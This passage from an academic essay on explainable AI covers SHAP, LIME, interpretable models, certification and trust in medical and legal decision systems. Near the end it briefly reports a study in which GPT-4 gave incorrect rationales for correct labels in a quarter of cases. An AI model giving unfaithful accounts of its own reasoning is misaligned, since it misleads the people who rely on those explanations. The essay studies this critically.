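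*A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017), which introduced SHAP, proved that only one scoring method of this additive kind has three desirable properties. *Robustness and Usefulness in AI Explanation Methods* (2022) lists them as local accuracy, missingness and consistency. Local accuracy means that the scores add up to the output, and missingness means that an absent input scores zero. Consistency means that if the model changes so that an input contributes at least as much as before in every combination of inputs, that input's score does not fall. None of these properties guarantees that a reader can answer a what-if question by subtracting a score.

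The scores also depend on the baseline. *Generating Counterfactual and Contrastive Explanations using SHAP* (2019) describes them as dividing up the difference between a prediction and the average prediction. If our ward had equal numbers of all four kinds of patient, the average risk would be 30%. Lactate would then score 17.5 and age 12.5, although neither the patient nor the model had changed. Exact scores are impractical to compute for models with many inputs, because each additional input doubles the number of combinations. The general shortcut in the original SHAP paper assumes that the inputs are independent and the model is linear, but the alarm's model is not linear.

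### The objection that these methods rationalise

Several critics believe that post-hoc explanations of models are no better than rationalisation, in which people decide on a hunch and think of respectable reasons afterwards.

Rudin argues that explanations based on a simplified copy of a model "must be wrong". If the copy matched the original perfectly, we could use the copy and discard the original. Since it does not match perfectly, it must misrepresent the original somewhere. A copy that agrees with the model in 90% of cases is wrong about it in the other 10%, and Rudin concludes that we can trust neither the explanation nor the model.

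This is a good argument against a simplified copy meant to cover every case. It is weaker against an explanation of one output, which can be completely accurate without replacing the model. "With normal lactate, the alarm would have stayed silent" is true of our patient, but the ward could not use it in place of the model. Whether we can trust a copy that agrees with the model in 90% of cases also depends on whether we can tell in which cases they disagree.

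Rudin's other argument is that a stand-in can match a model's outputs and still be wrong about how the model reaches them. Most models that predict rearrest use age and criminal history but not race. Because both are correlated with race in the data Rudin has worked with, a stand-in that uses race could imitate the predictions fairly well. The resulting explanation might be that the model predicted a person's arrest because they are black, which would be false. Rudin would rather call such results "trends" or "summaries of predictions". LIME avoids this error if its items are the model's own inputs, since it changes them and records what happens to the output. A stand-in fitted only to past records could still make the error.

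An explanation can also be accurate but give too little information. Rudin shows two nearly identical heatmaps for one photograph of a dog, one for the label "Siberian husky" and one for "transverse flute". Someone who saw only the first might think it explained why the network recognised a husky, but the second would then be an equally good explanation of why it recognised a flute.

Babic and Cohen focus on people who want to know what to do next. They imagine a law school that admits students based on undergraduate grades and LSAT scores. On invented data for 150 students, a linear model makes nine mistakes and a small neural network makes six, so the school chooses the network. It then fits a straight line to the network's curved boundary between acceptance and rejection, and uses the line to explain its decisions. The line and the curve almost coincide for applicants near the average.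 But for an applicant with an LSAT score of 175, the line puts the minimum grade average at about 3.0, when the network requires at least 3.4.

A defender of LIME could answer that the method would draw a new line for this applicant, close to her own scores. Babic and Cohen think this makes matters worse, because different applicants would then get different explanations of the same system. They call such explanations "insincere-by-design" and compare them to the excuse of someone who turns down a date by saying they never go out with men under six feet, and is later seen with a man who is five foot eight.

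The comparison does not quite work, because the person on the date stated a false general rule, and a local explanation does not have to state a general rule at all. High lactate counts for more in older patients on our ward, so accurate explanations for younger and older patients should differ. The mistake is to present one patient's scores as if they applied to everyone. Babic and Cohen make a stronger point when they say that even one applicant could receive several explanations. Our patient's lactate score, for example, varied between 30 and 40 depending on the choice of weights.

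In their later paper, Babic and colleagues put the objection in terms of motivating reasons, which actually moved someone to act, and normative reasons, which support the action. They argue that post-hoc methods are presented as giving motivating reasons but at best provide normative ones, and that we should openly ask for justification instead. In their description, LIME finds a linear model that would also have refused a loan to an applicant called Steve. This leaves out the most important step. Countless linear models would refuse Steve, and LIME chooses one that also matches what the original model does when his details change. The scores it gives his details therefore carry some information about why the original model refused him, even if they are imprecise.

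### Useful falsehoods

One possible reply to the objection draws on Páez's example of an underground map, which is useful even though it distorts distances. A simplified copy could likewise misrepresent most of a model's workings and still help someone understand a decision.

Fleisher (2022), in *Understanding, Idealization, and Explainable AI*, develops this reply in detail. He sets out the rationalisation objection as an argument with three premises:

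1. The stand-in does not compute the same function as the original model.
2. The stand-in does not represent the original model with perfect fidelity.
3. An explanation with both of these faults probably does not provide a significant degree of understanding.

Fleisher accepts the first two and rejects the third, because many successful scientific models have both faults. The ideal gas law treats the molecules of a gas as if they did not interact. The van der Waals equation is more accurate because it allows for their interactions, but students still learn something real about gases from the simpler law. Biologists use a model with an infinite, asexually reproducing population to explain why vampire bats share food with hungry neighbours. These assumptions are far from true, but they remove complications that would hide the long-term benefit of returning favours.

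Scientists call such deliberate falsehoods idealisations. Fleisher identifies three ways they help and argues that LIME helps in all three. They make a model simple enough to follow, flag what makes no difference by giving it an obviously false value such as zero, and direct attention to the pattern that interests us. For example, when LIME greys out everything in a photograph except a cat's face, it flags the rest of the picture as unimportant.

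Fleisher shows that a false stand-in can provide understanding, which defeats the objection in its most general form. But flagging works only if the reader can recognise what a zero means. A physicist knows that molecules interact and that the gas law leaves this out on purpose. The one-item stand-in for our alarm leaves out age, even though age accounted for the whole difference between our patient and the neighbour. A doctor who reads it cannot tell whether age is missing because it made no difference or because the method had room for only one input.

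Fleisher concedes that simplicity proves little, since anyone can invent a simple, false model. He also concedes that current methods often lack good support, because LIME and SHAP may rank different inputs first for the same output and some methods are easy to manipulate. He claims only that nothing in principle prevents these methods from providing understanding.

Mittelstadt and colleagues had already compared stand-ins to scientific models, but they drew a more cautious conclusion. Newtonian physics serves engineers well because they know when it fails, as with GPS satellites, which need corrections from general relativity. People who rely on a stand-in similarly need to know where it is accurate, where it fails and where nobody has checked. Otherwise, it may mislead them. Mittelstadt and colleagues complain that the field has generally avoided testing its stand-ins thoroughly enough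 to find out.

This condition seems right, but an average fidelity score does not meet it. Two stand-ins could each match the alarm for 90% of patients, with one failing on younger patients with high lactate and the other at random. The doctor could use the first safely by ignoring it for those patients. A warning such as "these scores describe this patient and cannot be subtracted" would also prevent the mistake about age, but it would not give the doctor the answer, which is available from the model itself in seconds.

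### Explanations that can fail a test

Even a well-documented simplified copy of a model may lead people to a wrong explanation. *Put it to the Test* (Boge and Mosig, 2025) illustrates this with scurvy. The British naval surgeon James Lind showed that lemons cured it, and from 1797 the navy gave every sailor a daily ration. But the remedy kept failing for more than a century because people boiled the juice, stored it in copper or replaced the lemons with West Indian limes, without knowing that this mattered. Only the identification of vitamin C in 1933 explained both the cures and the failures.

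Boge and Mosig conclude that explanations based on AI must make predictions that could turn out false, or they risk being "just so stories". A good test has a result we would expect if one explanation were true but not if its rival were. They are mainly interested in using AI to explain the world, for example by using a medical-image classifier to find out what distinguishes a tumour. A heatmap can suggest a hypothesis in such research, but researchers must then test it with new kinds of evidence, beyond the images they used to train and test the model.

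The same standard is easier to meet when we want to explain only the model. Suppose one doctor thinks that age adds 20 points regardless of lactate, and another thinks that it adds more when lactate is high. For a 60-year-old with high lactate, the first expects 40% and an alarm, and the second expects less. They can enter the case into the model to check their predictions. This can show that a doctor's interpretation of the Shapley scores is wrong, but it can't refute the scores themselves, because they don't predict what the model will output for a new case.

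In *Scientific Theory of a Black-Box*, Müller, Toborek and colleagues (2026) propose a more systematic version. They draw on van Fraassen's view that a scientific theory must be empirically adequate, meaning that it fits all the observations, but need not be true about what we cannot observe. A stand-in must therefore reproduce every recorded output of the original model. If a new output contradicts the stand-in, the people who maintain it must revise it by a published procedure. Müller and colleagues do not claim that the stand-in captures the model's "true reasoning".

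They tried this on a neural network that sorts abalone, a kind of shellfish, into three age groups. Their simplified copy was a set of rules about ranges of measurements, with at most three measurements in each rule. After processing 4,177 cases, 187 of which required an update, it had only 20 rules and matched the network on every case. The network was right only 64% of the time, so rules that reproduce its answers are also often wrong about an abalone's age group.

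Regular updates allow a simplified copy to be corrected when a new case shows that it is wrong. The rule "the alarm sounds whenever lactate is high" would be empirically adequate until the ward admitted a younger patient with high lactate and the alarm did not sound. Correcting the rule would then help with later patients, but it would be of little help to the doctor who had relied on the rule for that patient.

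Empirical adequacy also does not answer Rudin's point about race, because a stand-in could reproduce every recorded prediction while using different inputs from the original model. Müller and colleagues acknowledge that several stand-ins may fit equally well. To narrow the choice, they also require their rules to use inputs that LIME marks as important, so any mistakes LIME makes about which inputs matter carry over to the rules.

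### What proofs rule out

Better design cannot remove some limits on explanation methods. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves that no ranking of inputs can be faithful, stable and complete at once when the inputs carry overlapping information. A computer has checked the four-line central proof.

Suppose that lactate and blood acidity rise and fall together. Two models could then be equally accurate even though one relies more on lactate and the other more on acidity. A faithful ranking of the two measurements has to put lactate first for one model and acidity first for the other. A stable ranking has to be the same for both models. A complete ranking has to put one measurement first. No ranking can do all three, so a hospital has to give up one of these properties. It could, for example, give up completeness by reporting a tie.

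This result matters most if the hospital retrains its model every few months, or if a researcher treats the ranking as a discovery about the disease. It matters less to a doctor asking about the model running tonight, because the doctor needs a ranking that is faithful to that model but doesn't need it to fit a different one.

*We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (2026) proves a similar limit for what-if statements. Suppose a bank tells an applicant that it would have approved the loan if they had $1,000 less debt. If the bank's model could be any continuous function, this statement gives no information about what happens with $1,100 less debt, because the function could pass through the two known points and do anything between or beyond them. The statement becomes informative only with some guarantee that the result stays the same for similar cases.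 Knowing that the result would hold if one input increased further is not enough.

Real models are usually smoother than the worst cases the theorem allows, so people who generalise from a single what-if statement will often be right. But they are assuming that the model is smooth, which the statement does not guarantee. An interval statement, such as "at any age up to 75", provides part of that guarantee.

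### Using an interpretable model instead

Rudin proposes using an interpretable model instead of a black box. She rejects the common assumption among researchers that such a model must be less accurate, at least for data with meaningful variables, such as age or the number of missed payments. When such data are carefully prepared, simple and complicated methods often perform about equally well.

Her main example is a project to predict failures in New York City's electrical grid. The data included repair notes, inspection reports and records of cables going back to the 1890s. On any fixed version of the data, the performance of different algorithms varied by at most 1%. The team gained much more from seeing what a model was doing, because this revealed mistakes in the data and false assumptions about where the data came from. The most accurate models were simple.

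Simple models can be hard to find, however. One approach is to search for the set of rules that minimises

share of training cases misclassified + λ × number of rules

The number λ is the penalty for each extra rule. If λ is 0.01, a rule is worth adding only if it reduces the error rate by at least one percentage point. Checking every possible rule set could take longer than the age of the universe, even for fairly small data sets. Rudin and others have developed shortcuts, and one program found the best short list of rules for a set of criminal records in under a minute.

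Interpretable models also face practical obstacles. An expert in the field has to decide what would make a model interpretable there, and many organisations lack such experts. Companies that charge for each prediction may have little to sell once everyone can see the model's rules. Rudin therefore suggests banning black boxes for certain high-stakes decisions whenever an equally accurate interpretable model exists. A weaker rule would require anyone who introduces a black box to report how well interpretable methods perform on the same task.

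The weaker proposal is attractive because it would replace a general dispute about accuracy with a measurement for each task. In the invented law school, the linear model made three more mistakes in 150. An applicant might accept that in return for knowing what to improve, but a cancer patient might not accept the same increase in missed tumours. Babic and Cohen also want institutions to face this choice directly instead of hoping that post-hoc explanations will remove it.

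Rudin's evidence is weakest for images and text, where a single pixel or word means little. She reports that researchers have built some forms of interpretability into image classifiers without losing accuracy. Babic and colleagues reply that an equally good simple model may be very hard to find for such data, and in some cases may not exist. The difficulty is greatest with large language models, because they can answer questions on almost any subject and nobody has a short list of rules that could do the same.

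### When a language model explains its own answer

A language model can also explain its own answers. If a doctor asks one whether a patient needs urgent attention and then asks why, it will write a fluent reply that may mention lactate and age. This reply is an unusual kind of post-hoc explanation. LIME fits its scores to the original model's outputs, so anyone can measure how closely the two match. The language model generates its reason much as it generated its answer, and nothing in that process compares the reason with whatever produced the answer.

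Babic and colleagues doubt that large language models can supply the "reasons or principal factors" behind their outputs, as a 2022 Canadian bill would have required. Their doubt is reasonable, but it doesn't show that a particular explanation is false. Showing that requires the kind of test Boge and Mosig demand.

The doctor could remove the lactate reading from the patient's notes and ask the model again. If lactate was decisive according to the model's explanation but the answer stays the same, the explanation is doubtful. The doctor could also add something that shouldn't matter, such as a colleague's remark that the patient is probably fine. If this changes the answer and the new explanation mentions only lactate and age, the explanation has left out a factor that affected the answer. Because a language model's output is usually partly random, the doctor would have to run each version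 many times and compare how often the answers differ.

If a patient has two signs that are each enough for an urgent referral, removing one won't change the model's answer, even though the model used both. Removing them one at a time and then together would reveal this. A model may also name the right factors but misdescribe how they combine, the same mistake the Shapley scores led our doctor to make about age. To catch this mistake, the doctor would have to use the model's explanation to predict its answer for a new patient.

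An explanation that fails such tests may still be useful. If it contains a sound argument, it justifies the answer, and that may be enough for a reader who only wants to know whether the answer is right. But a developer looking for a fault, or a patient who suspects discrimination, needs to know what actually changed the output.

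## The case for trust without understanding

Several philosophers believe that most people who rely on AI do not need to know what produced its outputs if they have other good reasons to act on them.

### Medicines that work for unknown reasons

The philosopher Alex John London argued in 2019 that medicine has long relied on treatments without understanding how they work. In two of his examples, quoted by Buijsman, doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century without knowing how it worked, and they have used lithium to stabilise mood for half a century although nobody is sure why it helps. Experience showed that both drugs worked, and that was reason enough to prescribe them. London adds that doctors' own judgement is often opaque. When they adjust a treatment for a patient's age or other illnesses, it may be unclear what information they are using.

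London also warns that explanations can do harm. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy to less drastic operations because a theory of breast cancer implied that removing more tissue would make the cancer less likely to return. Clinical trials eventually showed that the theory was false. London therefore considers it more important to test whether something works than to explain why it should. If a hospital chose an explainable model that finds 88 of every 100 tumours over a black box that finds 92, it would miss four more tumours in every hundred.

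London attaches conditions to this. Developers should test a model on data from several places, compare it with existing care in trials, and keep checking it once it is in use. Hospitals should use it only for the tasks on which it has passed these tests. The argument also depends on the assumption that explainability reduces accuracy. Where an interpretable model performs equally well, as Rudin says often happens, London's argument gives no reason to prefer the black box.

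Buijsman objects to London's comparison of AI with drugs. Doctors make decisions about drugs, whereas a diagnostic model helps them make decisions. A doctor who prescribes lithium may not know how it acts on the brain, but can still give a reason for prescribing it to this patient that other doctors can assess, for example that it has helped others with similar symptoms. Buijsman thinks the treatments based on false theories even count against London's argument, because they show that it matters what a decision was based on.

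London could answer that a doctor who follows a well-tested model also has a reason that colleagues can assess, namely that the model was right about most patients in the trials. But this reason would be the same for every patient, while the reason for prescribing lithium includes this patient's symptoms. A doctor who has only the trial results has to assume that this patient is similar to the trial patients in the relevant ways.

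### Trust in a reliable process

Durán and Jongsma (2021), in *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?*, use the theory of knowledge to support the case for trust based on tested accuracy. They start from reliabilism, which holds that a belief is justified if it comes from a process that usually produces true beliefs. On this view, people were justified in trusting their eyesight long before anyone knew how the eye works. Durán and Jongsma's example is dose-AI, a hypothetical system that calculates chemotherapy doses. If dose-AI gets most doses right, the medical staff are justified in believing its next result.

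A good record is evidence of reliability, but an unreliable system can also have a run of luck. Durán and Jongsma therefore look for four indicators that a system's success will continue:

1. Developers have checked its results against known solutions and experimental data.
2. Its results reflect core features of the model and do not depend on some artificial simplification.
3. Similar methods have a history of successes and failures that people can learn from.
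4. Experts in the field have evaluated it.

They say that none of this requires transparency, by which they mean making a model's inner workings interpretable to people. This is hard to reconcile with a later passage in the paper, where they suggest transparency as a further indicator and call it "necessary, although not sufficient" for establishing reliability.

Their main argument against relying on transparency is that it leads to an infinite regress. Suppose a tool produces a heatmap to explain a skin-cancer classifier. The heatmap may look convincing, but the user has no reason to believe it shows what the classifier did. To justify that belief, someone would have to explain the tool, and then explain that explanation. Afroogh and colleagues offer a formal version, in which an imperfect stand-in for a model needs a third model to explain how the two are related, then a fourth, and so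 on.

Buijsman replies that explanation tools are usually not black boxes themselves, so what matters is whether their explanations are accurate. We can check a what-if statement directly by running the model on the changed input. We also need to check where an imperfect stand-in disagrees with the model, but this doesn't require a third model. The regress therefore ends with a test, and reliabilists can hardly object, since they also rely on tests to justify trusting the original model.

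Durán and Jongsma do not think a reliable output settles what doctors should do. They describe an algorithm that detects an increased risk of a dangerous infection in premature babies. Some doctors would give antibiotics immediately, while others would wait for symptoms, because antibiotics have side effects and some of the babies would never have become ill. Both groups may believe the algorithm, and both put safety first.

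*On the Justified Use of AI Decision Support in Evidence-Based Medicine* agrees with Durán and Jongsma that an output cannot by itself tell a clinician what to do. Unlike them, it argues that clinicians also need an explanation of why the system produced its output, and that validation alone seems insufficient within evidence-based medicine.

### When a good record misleads

Suppose a hospital tests a model that answers a yes-or-no question about each patient. All the figures are invented.

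| Patients | Number tested | Correct answers | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without kidney disease | 900 | 855 | 95% |
| With kidney disease | 100 | 45 | 45% |
| All | 1,000 | 900 | 90% |

A second hospital buys the model because of its 90% accuracy, but half the patients there have kidney disease. If the model performs as before within each group, its overall accuracy will fall to 70%. Durán and Jongsma accept that reliability can vary in this way. They note that Watson for Oncology, a system that recommends cancer treatments, was not equally reliable at the Memorial Sloan Kettering Cancer Center in New York and at the Rigshospitalet in Copenhagen.

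The table also shows why an average is weak evidence about one patient. At the first hospital, a doctor who relies on the 90% figure for someone with kidney disease would do better to toss a coin. Reporting accuracy separately for each group would help. But this patient may also be 84, have diabetes and take an unusual drug, and the test may have included nobody with that combination. A model that reports its confidence in each answer has a similar limitation. Even if it is right in 80% of the cases where it reports 80% confidence, that figure is an average over those cases.

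London's recommendation to test in several places and keep testing would catch many of these problems, but it works best when someone already suspects which patients or conditions to examine. Afroogh and colleagues describe sepsis models that doctors relied on too much, partly because of the accompanying explanations. The models had learned to detect patterns in the hospital's workflow rather than the physiology of the disease. Such a model could do well in tests at one hospital and fail when the staff changed their routine. Afroogh and colleagues use the case to criticise post-hoc explanations, but it also shows the value of knowing what a model responds to, because a hospital that knew would retest the model before changing its routine.

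Acting on a model's predictions can also make them less accurate than its record suggests. Zerilli, in *Explaining Machine Learning Decisions*, discusses a system that might associate asthma with recovery from pneumonia. Asthmatic patients have better chances because doctors treat them more aggressively, not because asthma protects them. London points out that such a prediction is correct about who is most likely to die under standard care. But if a hospital used the prediction to decide who needs intensive treatment, asthmatic patients would get less of the care that had kept them alive, and the prediction would become false.

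Past data could not reveal this danger, because the asthmatic patients in those data had received the extra care. A trial could reveal it, though perhaps only after some patients had been harmed. A doctor who saw that the model treated asthma as a good sign could ask why before any trial began. The doctor would still need medical knowledge to answer, because the model contains only the association between asthma and better outcomes.

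### Justifying a decision instead of explaining it

Babic and colleagues propose that people affected by automated decisions should receive a justification instead of an explanation. They illustrate the difference with John, who fears he has caught a blood-borne disease. He donates blood, and his motivating reason is that he knows the transfusion service will test it and tell him the result. But he lacks a good normative reason for donating, because his own doctor could have tested him without putting anyone else at risk.

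Courts often ask only for normative reasons. When a US federal appeals court reviews a trial, it usually accepts the trial court's findings of fact and looks for legal errors. The appeal judges assess the reasons in the trial judge's written opinion without investigating whether the judge, perhaps a former prosecutor, was moved by sympathy for the police. Babic and colleagues add that judges may not know their own motives, so a human mind is also something of a black box.

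They apply this to Tom, a patient whom an algorithm has placed low in the queue for a kidney. LIME might list the inputs that lowered his position, but the list would not show that he deserved to be placed there. A justification would compare his need for a kidney, his chance of a successful transplant and the healthy years he could expect from it with those of other patients. It might also rule out any use of his race or religion, whatever the consequences.

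In an extreme version of the case, Tom is 57th in a queue of 100 people who need a kidney. White patients in their fifties and in poor health hold the first 50 places. The other 50 patients, including Tom, are Black, in their twenties and otherwise healthy. Babic and colleagues find it hard to see how anyone could justify this order. Choosing at random might be defensible in some emergencies, such as a vaccine shortage, but they think it would normally be a wrong way to allocate organs.

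This proposal addresses a question that a technical explanation can leave open. Tom might understand every step of the calculation and still not know whether it was fair. Another example is a model that predicts when patients will die. Explaining its prediction would not settle whether a doctor should tell the patient.

According to Buijsman, the philosopher Scott Robbins argued that if we already know which considerations justify a decision, we could program them into a transparent system instead of using a learned model. Buijsman replies that people can often judge a decision without being able to write rules for making it. For example, we can recognise good driving but struggle to describe fully how to drive. Babic and colleagues add that a law school might agree to consider only grades and test scores and still need a model to find the best way to combine them.

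Justification is harder to separate from explanation than the proposal suggests. If part of Tom's justification is that his race played no role, someone has to know what did play a role. Good reasons for his position cannot show that race played no role, because an algorithm could have used his race and still placed him where a fair one would have.

Another example from Babic and colleagues has the same difficulty. During a flu outbreak, a hospital decides to treat the sickest patients first, and Black patients are four times as likely as white patients to be refused treatment. Babic and colleagues say that this may be acceptable if the white patients really were sicker, but perhaps not if the hospital was worse at recognising illness in Black patients. To judge the policy, the hospital has to find the cause of the disparity, though it may not need to look inside a model to do so.

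The comparison with appeals also has an exception, which Babic and colleagues acknowledge. If a trial judge took a bribe, the appeal court would want to know, even if the written opinion was persuasive. One reason is that a bribed judge's written reasons do not determine the verdict, so they may fit this case and be ignored in the next one. Similarly, a hospital that writes good justifications for a black box's past decisions has no assurance that it will be able to justify the model's future ones.

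### The red sports car

Babic and colleagues also argue that understanding a system does not guarantee trust in it. They imagine a simple, transparent rule for allocating organs that weighs widely accepted factors appropriately but cuts a patient's chances by a tenth for driving a red sports car. Anyone who reads the rule will fully understand it, and will trust it less because of the penalty for the car.

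The example establishes their point. But suppose the same penalty were hidden inside a black box. Suppose also that half of all patients would receive a kidney within two years without the penalty, and that the penalty lowers this to 45% for drivers of red sports cars. If one patient in 100 drives such a car, the penalty would deprive about five patients in every 10,000 of a kidney in that period, and those kidneys would go to other people. The overall results would look almost the same.

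An auditor who could read the rule would find the penalty quickly, but one who knew only the outcomes would have trouble. The second auditor would have to think of asking what car each patient drove. A standard statistical test would then need about 780 drivers of red sports cars, and therefore the records of some 78,000 patients, to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 50% to 45%.

People can trust a system they do not understand, but understanding it is one way to discover that their trust was misplaced. Babic and colleagues note in a footnote that learning how a process works can be enough to make someone distrust it. In Jacovi and colleagues' terms, some of the patients' trust in the hidden rule would be unwarranted, because they would trust it just as much with the penalty as without it.

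The auditor could find the penalty without understanding the whole model. After seeing a list of its inputs, the auditor would ask why a hospital was recording cars at all, and could then change that one entry to see how it affected a patient's chances. This is close to functional understanding. This method would be less effective if the model penalised people through an input that looked harmless, such as a postcode. The auditor might then also need to know who lives where.

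### Reasons like those people give one another

Zerilli defends a middle position. Someone judging whether a decision was justified needs an explanation, but the explanation does not have to be complete or describe the model's inner workings. A short statement of reasons is often enough, provided it also predicts what the system will do.

Part of the argument is that machines should meet the same standards as the people they replace, unless there is a special reason to treat them differently. When a city council bans tall buildings, we can explain the decision by saying that the council wanted to protect parks and believed the ban would do so, without scanning its members' brains. The philosopher Daniel Dennett calls this the intentional stance, in which we treat something as a rational agent with beliefs and desires. We are entitled to do so if it helps us predict the thing's behaviour.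 For instance, we can predict a chess program's moves by assuming that it knows the rules and wants to win.

Zerilli applies this to a network that assigns risk scores to prisoners seeking parole. The network has 80 inputs, but its learned "beliefs" might include a simple rule that people over 21 are high risk if their offence rates above 8 for seriousness on a scale of 1 to 10. With this rule and a few others like it, an observer could predict that a well-behaved 18-year-old who has committed a first offence of seriousness 7 will get a low score. Such predictions act as a check on the explanation, because if the stated reasons influenced the decision, the same reasons should lead to the same result again.

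Such an explanation can be enough to reject a decision. If a tool treats Hispanic heritage, or a brother's conviction for picketing, as a sign of criminality, a prisoner can challenge the score without knowing anything about the network's layers. Zerilli also cites the wolf classifier's reliance on snow.

Zerilli's standard for prediction is less demanding than it first appears. An explanation has to predict the system's outputs significantly better than chance, and at least as well as people's stated reasons predict their decisions. Zerilli concedes that it may be impossible to measure how well people's reasons do this. An explanation could also meet the standard and still be wrong about a particular decision, just as a model with 90% accuracy can be wrong about a particular patient.

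An explanation can also predict a model's scores accurately and still name the wrong factor. In Rudin's example, the explanation cites race when the model used age and criminal history. Zerilli admits that this would be somewhat misleading but considers it valuable if it predicts the scores accurately, because it would reveal that these factors are correlated with race. But a prison service that believed the explanation might try to fix the model by removing race from the inputs, which would change nothing because race was never among them. To find the mistake, the service would have to look at people whose age and record are unusual for their race, because their scores would follow their age and record rather than their race.

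The comparison with people has limits as well. A prejudiced model can affect every parole case in the country, far more than a single prejudiced officer could, which may justify demanding more from the model. Zerilli also assumes that these systems are too simple to have deceptive motives, so we can take their "reasons" in good faith. That is plausible for a network that only produces risk scores, but language models generate their own explanations, which can be wrong even when the answer is right. Afroogh and colleagues cite a study of news verification in which 25% of GPT-4's explanations gave incorrect rationales for correct labels.

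Zerilli accepts that some cases call for a deeper explanation, such as when a system malfunctions and needs repair, or when it relies on a correlation nobody can make sense of, so that people know the system's reason but cannot tell whether it is a good one. The link between asthma and recovery would have been such a correlation if doctors had not known about the extra treatment.

### Finding out who is to blame

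After a decision has done harm, a model's past reliability is of limited use in working out who is responsible. Suppose a 60-year-old with high lactate deteriorates on our ward after the alarm stayed silent. The model's risk estimate of 30% may have been correct, and the patient was one of the three in ten who deteriorate. Or the hospital may have set the alarm's threshold too high, the manufacturer may have trained the model on too few patients of this kind, or a nurse may have entered the wrong age. Each explanation makes a different person responsible, or nobody, and we cannot tell from the alarm's accuracy which one is right.

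Durán and Jongsma reply that doctors can be responsible for equipment they do not fully understand. Few doctors could explain how an MRI scanner works, but doctors control it well enough to answer for its use, including mistakes it causes. This settles in advance who must answer for the harm, but it does not show whether the doctor did anything wrong or what the hospital should change. Babic and colleagues similarly say that when an algorithmic decision is unjustified, the people responsible for it deserve blame, but someone still has to work out who those people are.

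Explanation methods may not help much with that. In an earlier article quoted by HealthExec, a trade publication, Babic and co-authors call the link between explainability and accountability a possible "red herring". A medical AI system may have several components, each of them a black box, and an investigator would have to combine a series of partial explanations. This is a good reason not to expect the doctor's screen to show who was at fault, but a weaker reason not to keep the means to find out. On our ward, an investigator could learn a lot from a record of the inputs, the model version and the threshold in force that night.

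According to *Scientific Explanations in Health Sciences*, Christian Herzog argues against London that accuracy alone is not enough for trust, which also requires justification, transparency and accountability in the whole system of people and technology around the model. The kidney-disease, sports-car and silent-alarm cases support the claim about accuracy. They do not show that every user needs an explanation of every output, because the hospital, the manufacturer or a regulator could provide much of what Herzog asks for.

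### Who has to understand

Afroogh and colleagues would have experts in each field test AI systems against established knowledge and real outcomes, and certify those that perform well. Users would rely on the certified outputs, much as patients rely on doctors without studying pharmacology. Researchers would keep studying how the models work, because that knowledge has scientific value and helps to improve them. On this view, a hospital can use a black-box system accountably without explaining it to its users.

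Both papers use paracetamol, known in the United States as acetaminophen, as their example of how trust without understanding can succeed. People have taken it safely for decades although scientists do not fully understand how it works. Babic and colleagues attribute much of the public's trust in medicines to the institutions that test and approve them. If people believed that the US Food and Drug Administration had no interest in patients' safety, its approval would not reassure them. Babic and colleagues also acknowledge that institutions can abuse this trust.

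Certification therefore moves some of the need for understanding from the user to the certifier. A certifier who only counted correct answers would probably miss the red sports car penalty. To find it, the certifier would have to know which inputs the model uses and what happens when they change. To judge whether the results apply at another hospital, the certifier would also have to know which patients were in the tests and how staff had treated them.

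The MRI scanner shows how such a division of labour can work. Buijsman uses it for the opposite purpose from Durán and Jongsma, pointing out that we can explain in detail how these machines function. Both observations are correct, because the engineers understand the machines even though the doctors do not. It may be that nobody understands a large neural network in that way, in which case the certifier has to rely more on tests, as regulators do with paracetamol. But the drug in paracetamol stays the same, while a developer may retrain a model every few months, and a certificate for the old version is little evidence about the new one.

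Systems that act on their own are even harder to certify. Afroogh and colleagues discuss groups of AI agents that choose which tools to use and in what order, so their interactions can create hazards even if each model passed its tests separately. They recommend monitoring such systems while they run, enforcing rules on what they may do, and keeping records that nobody can secretly alter.

Scientists have a similar disagreement about their own use of AI. Inkeri Koskinen argued in 2023 that science depends on justified trust between scientists, and that opaque AI is incompatible with such trust, partly because an AI application cannot be an appropriate object of it. Peters (2024), in *Living with Uncertainty*, replies that this trust does not require full transparency. If Peters is right, the important questions are which facts about a system its users need and who can supply them.

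A certifier cannot supply everything a doctor needs to know when deciding whether to trust an alarm. If the laboratory calls to say that it may have mixed up two blood samples, the alarm's certificate is still valid and the model is working as it did in the tests. But only the doctor knows that tonight's lactate reading is in doubt, and the doctor must find out whether the alarm depends on it.

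## Medicine: what doctors and patients need from an explanation

The doctor who has heard about the mixed-up blood samples would use an explanation to decide whether to override the alarm. Medical staff also use explanations to choose a treatment and to tell the patient why they chose it. These three uses require different information.

To override the alarm, the doctor needs to know which inputs the output depends on and compare them with facts the model lacks. Learning that the model would have given 20% if lactate had been normal is enough. The doctor does not need to know whether lactate contributes to the illness.

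The doctor choosing a treatment needs to know what will happen to the patient under each option. A drug that only lowered lactate might silence the alarm and leave an infection untreated.

The patient needs reasons for accepting or refusing treatment, and these may have little to do with the model. Someone with an infection can make a sensible decision about antibiotics without hearing about the model's alarm.

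### Why choosing a treatment requires causes

In the 1990s, a US research project trained several models to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit high-risk patients and treat the others at home. According to Rich Caruana, a computer scientist who worked on the project, a neural network did best. Given one patient who had died and one who had survived, it ranked the first as the higher risk 86% of the time, compared with 77% for a simpler statistical model. But another program trained on the same records produced readable rules, one of which was that asthma lowered the risk of death.

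Zerilli and London discuss this association, which arose because asthmatic patients had received more intensive care. The project's researchers rejected the neural network because it had probably learned the same pattern, and they could not tell what else it had learned.

Some invented figures show why an accurate explanation of the model would not have helped a doctor choose the treatment.

| Pneumonia patients | Care they received | Deaths per 100 with that care | Deaths per 100 if treated at home |
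|---|---|---|---|
| Without asthma | Ordinary ward | 10 | 12 |
| With asthma | Intensive care | 5 | 20 |

A model trained on these records gives an asthmatic patient a 5% risk of death. A feature attribution would correctly show that asthma lowered the output by 5 percentage points, and a what-if answer that the same patient without asthma would have got 10%. But a doctor who sent the patient home because of either explanation would raise the risk of death to 20%. The doctor needs to know how the patient's survival depends on care, and both explanations describe only how the model's output depends on the patient's record.

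No explanation method could have produced the 20% figure, because the records contain no asthmatic patients treated at home. In 2015, however, Caruana and colleagues fitted an interpretable model to pneumonia data and found that it predicted lower risk for patients with asthma, chronic lung disease or a history of chest pain. Doctors could suspect that each of these groups had received extra care, and correct the model.

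### Causability

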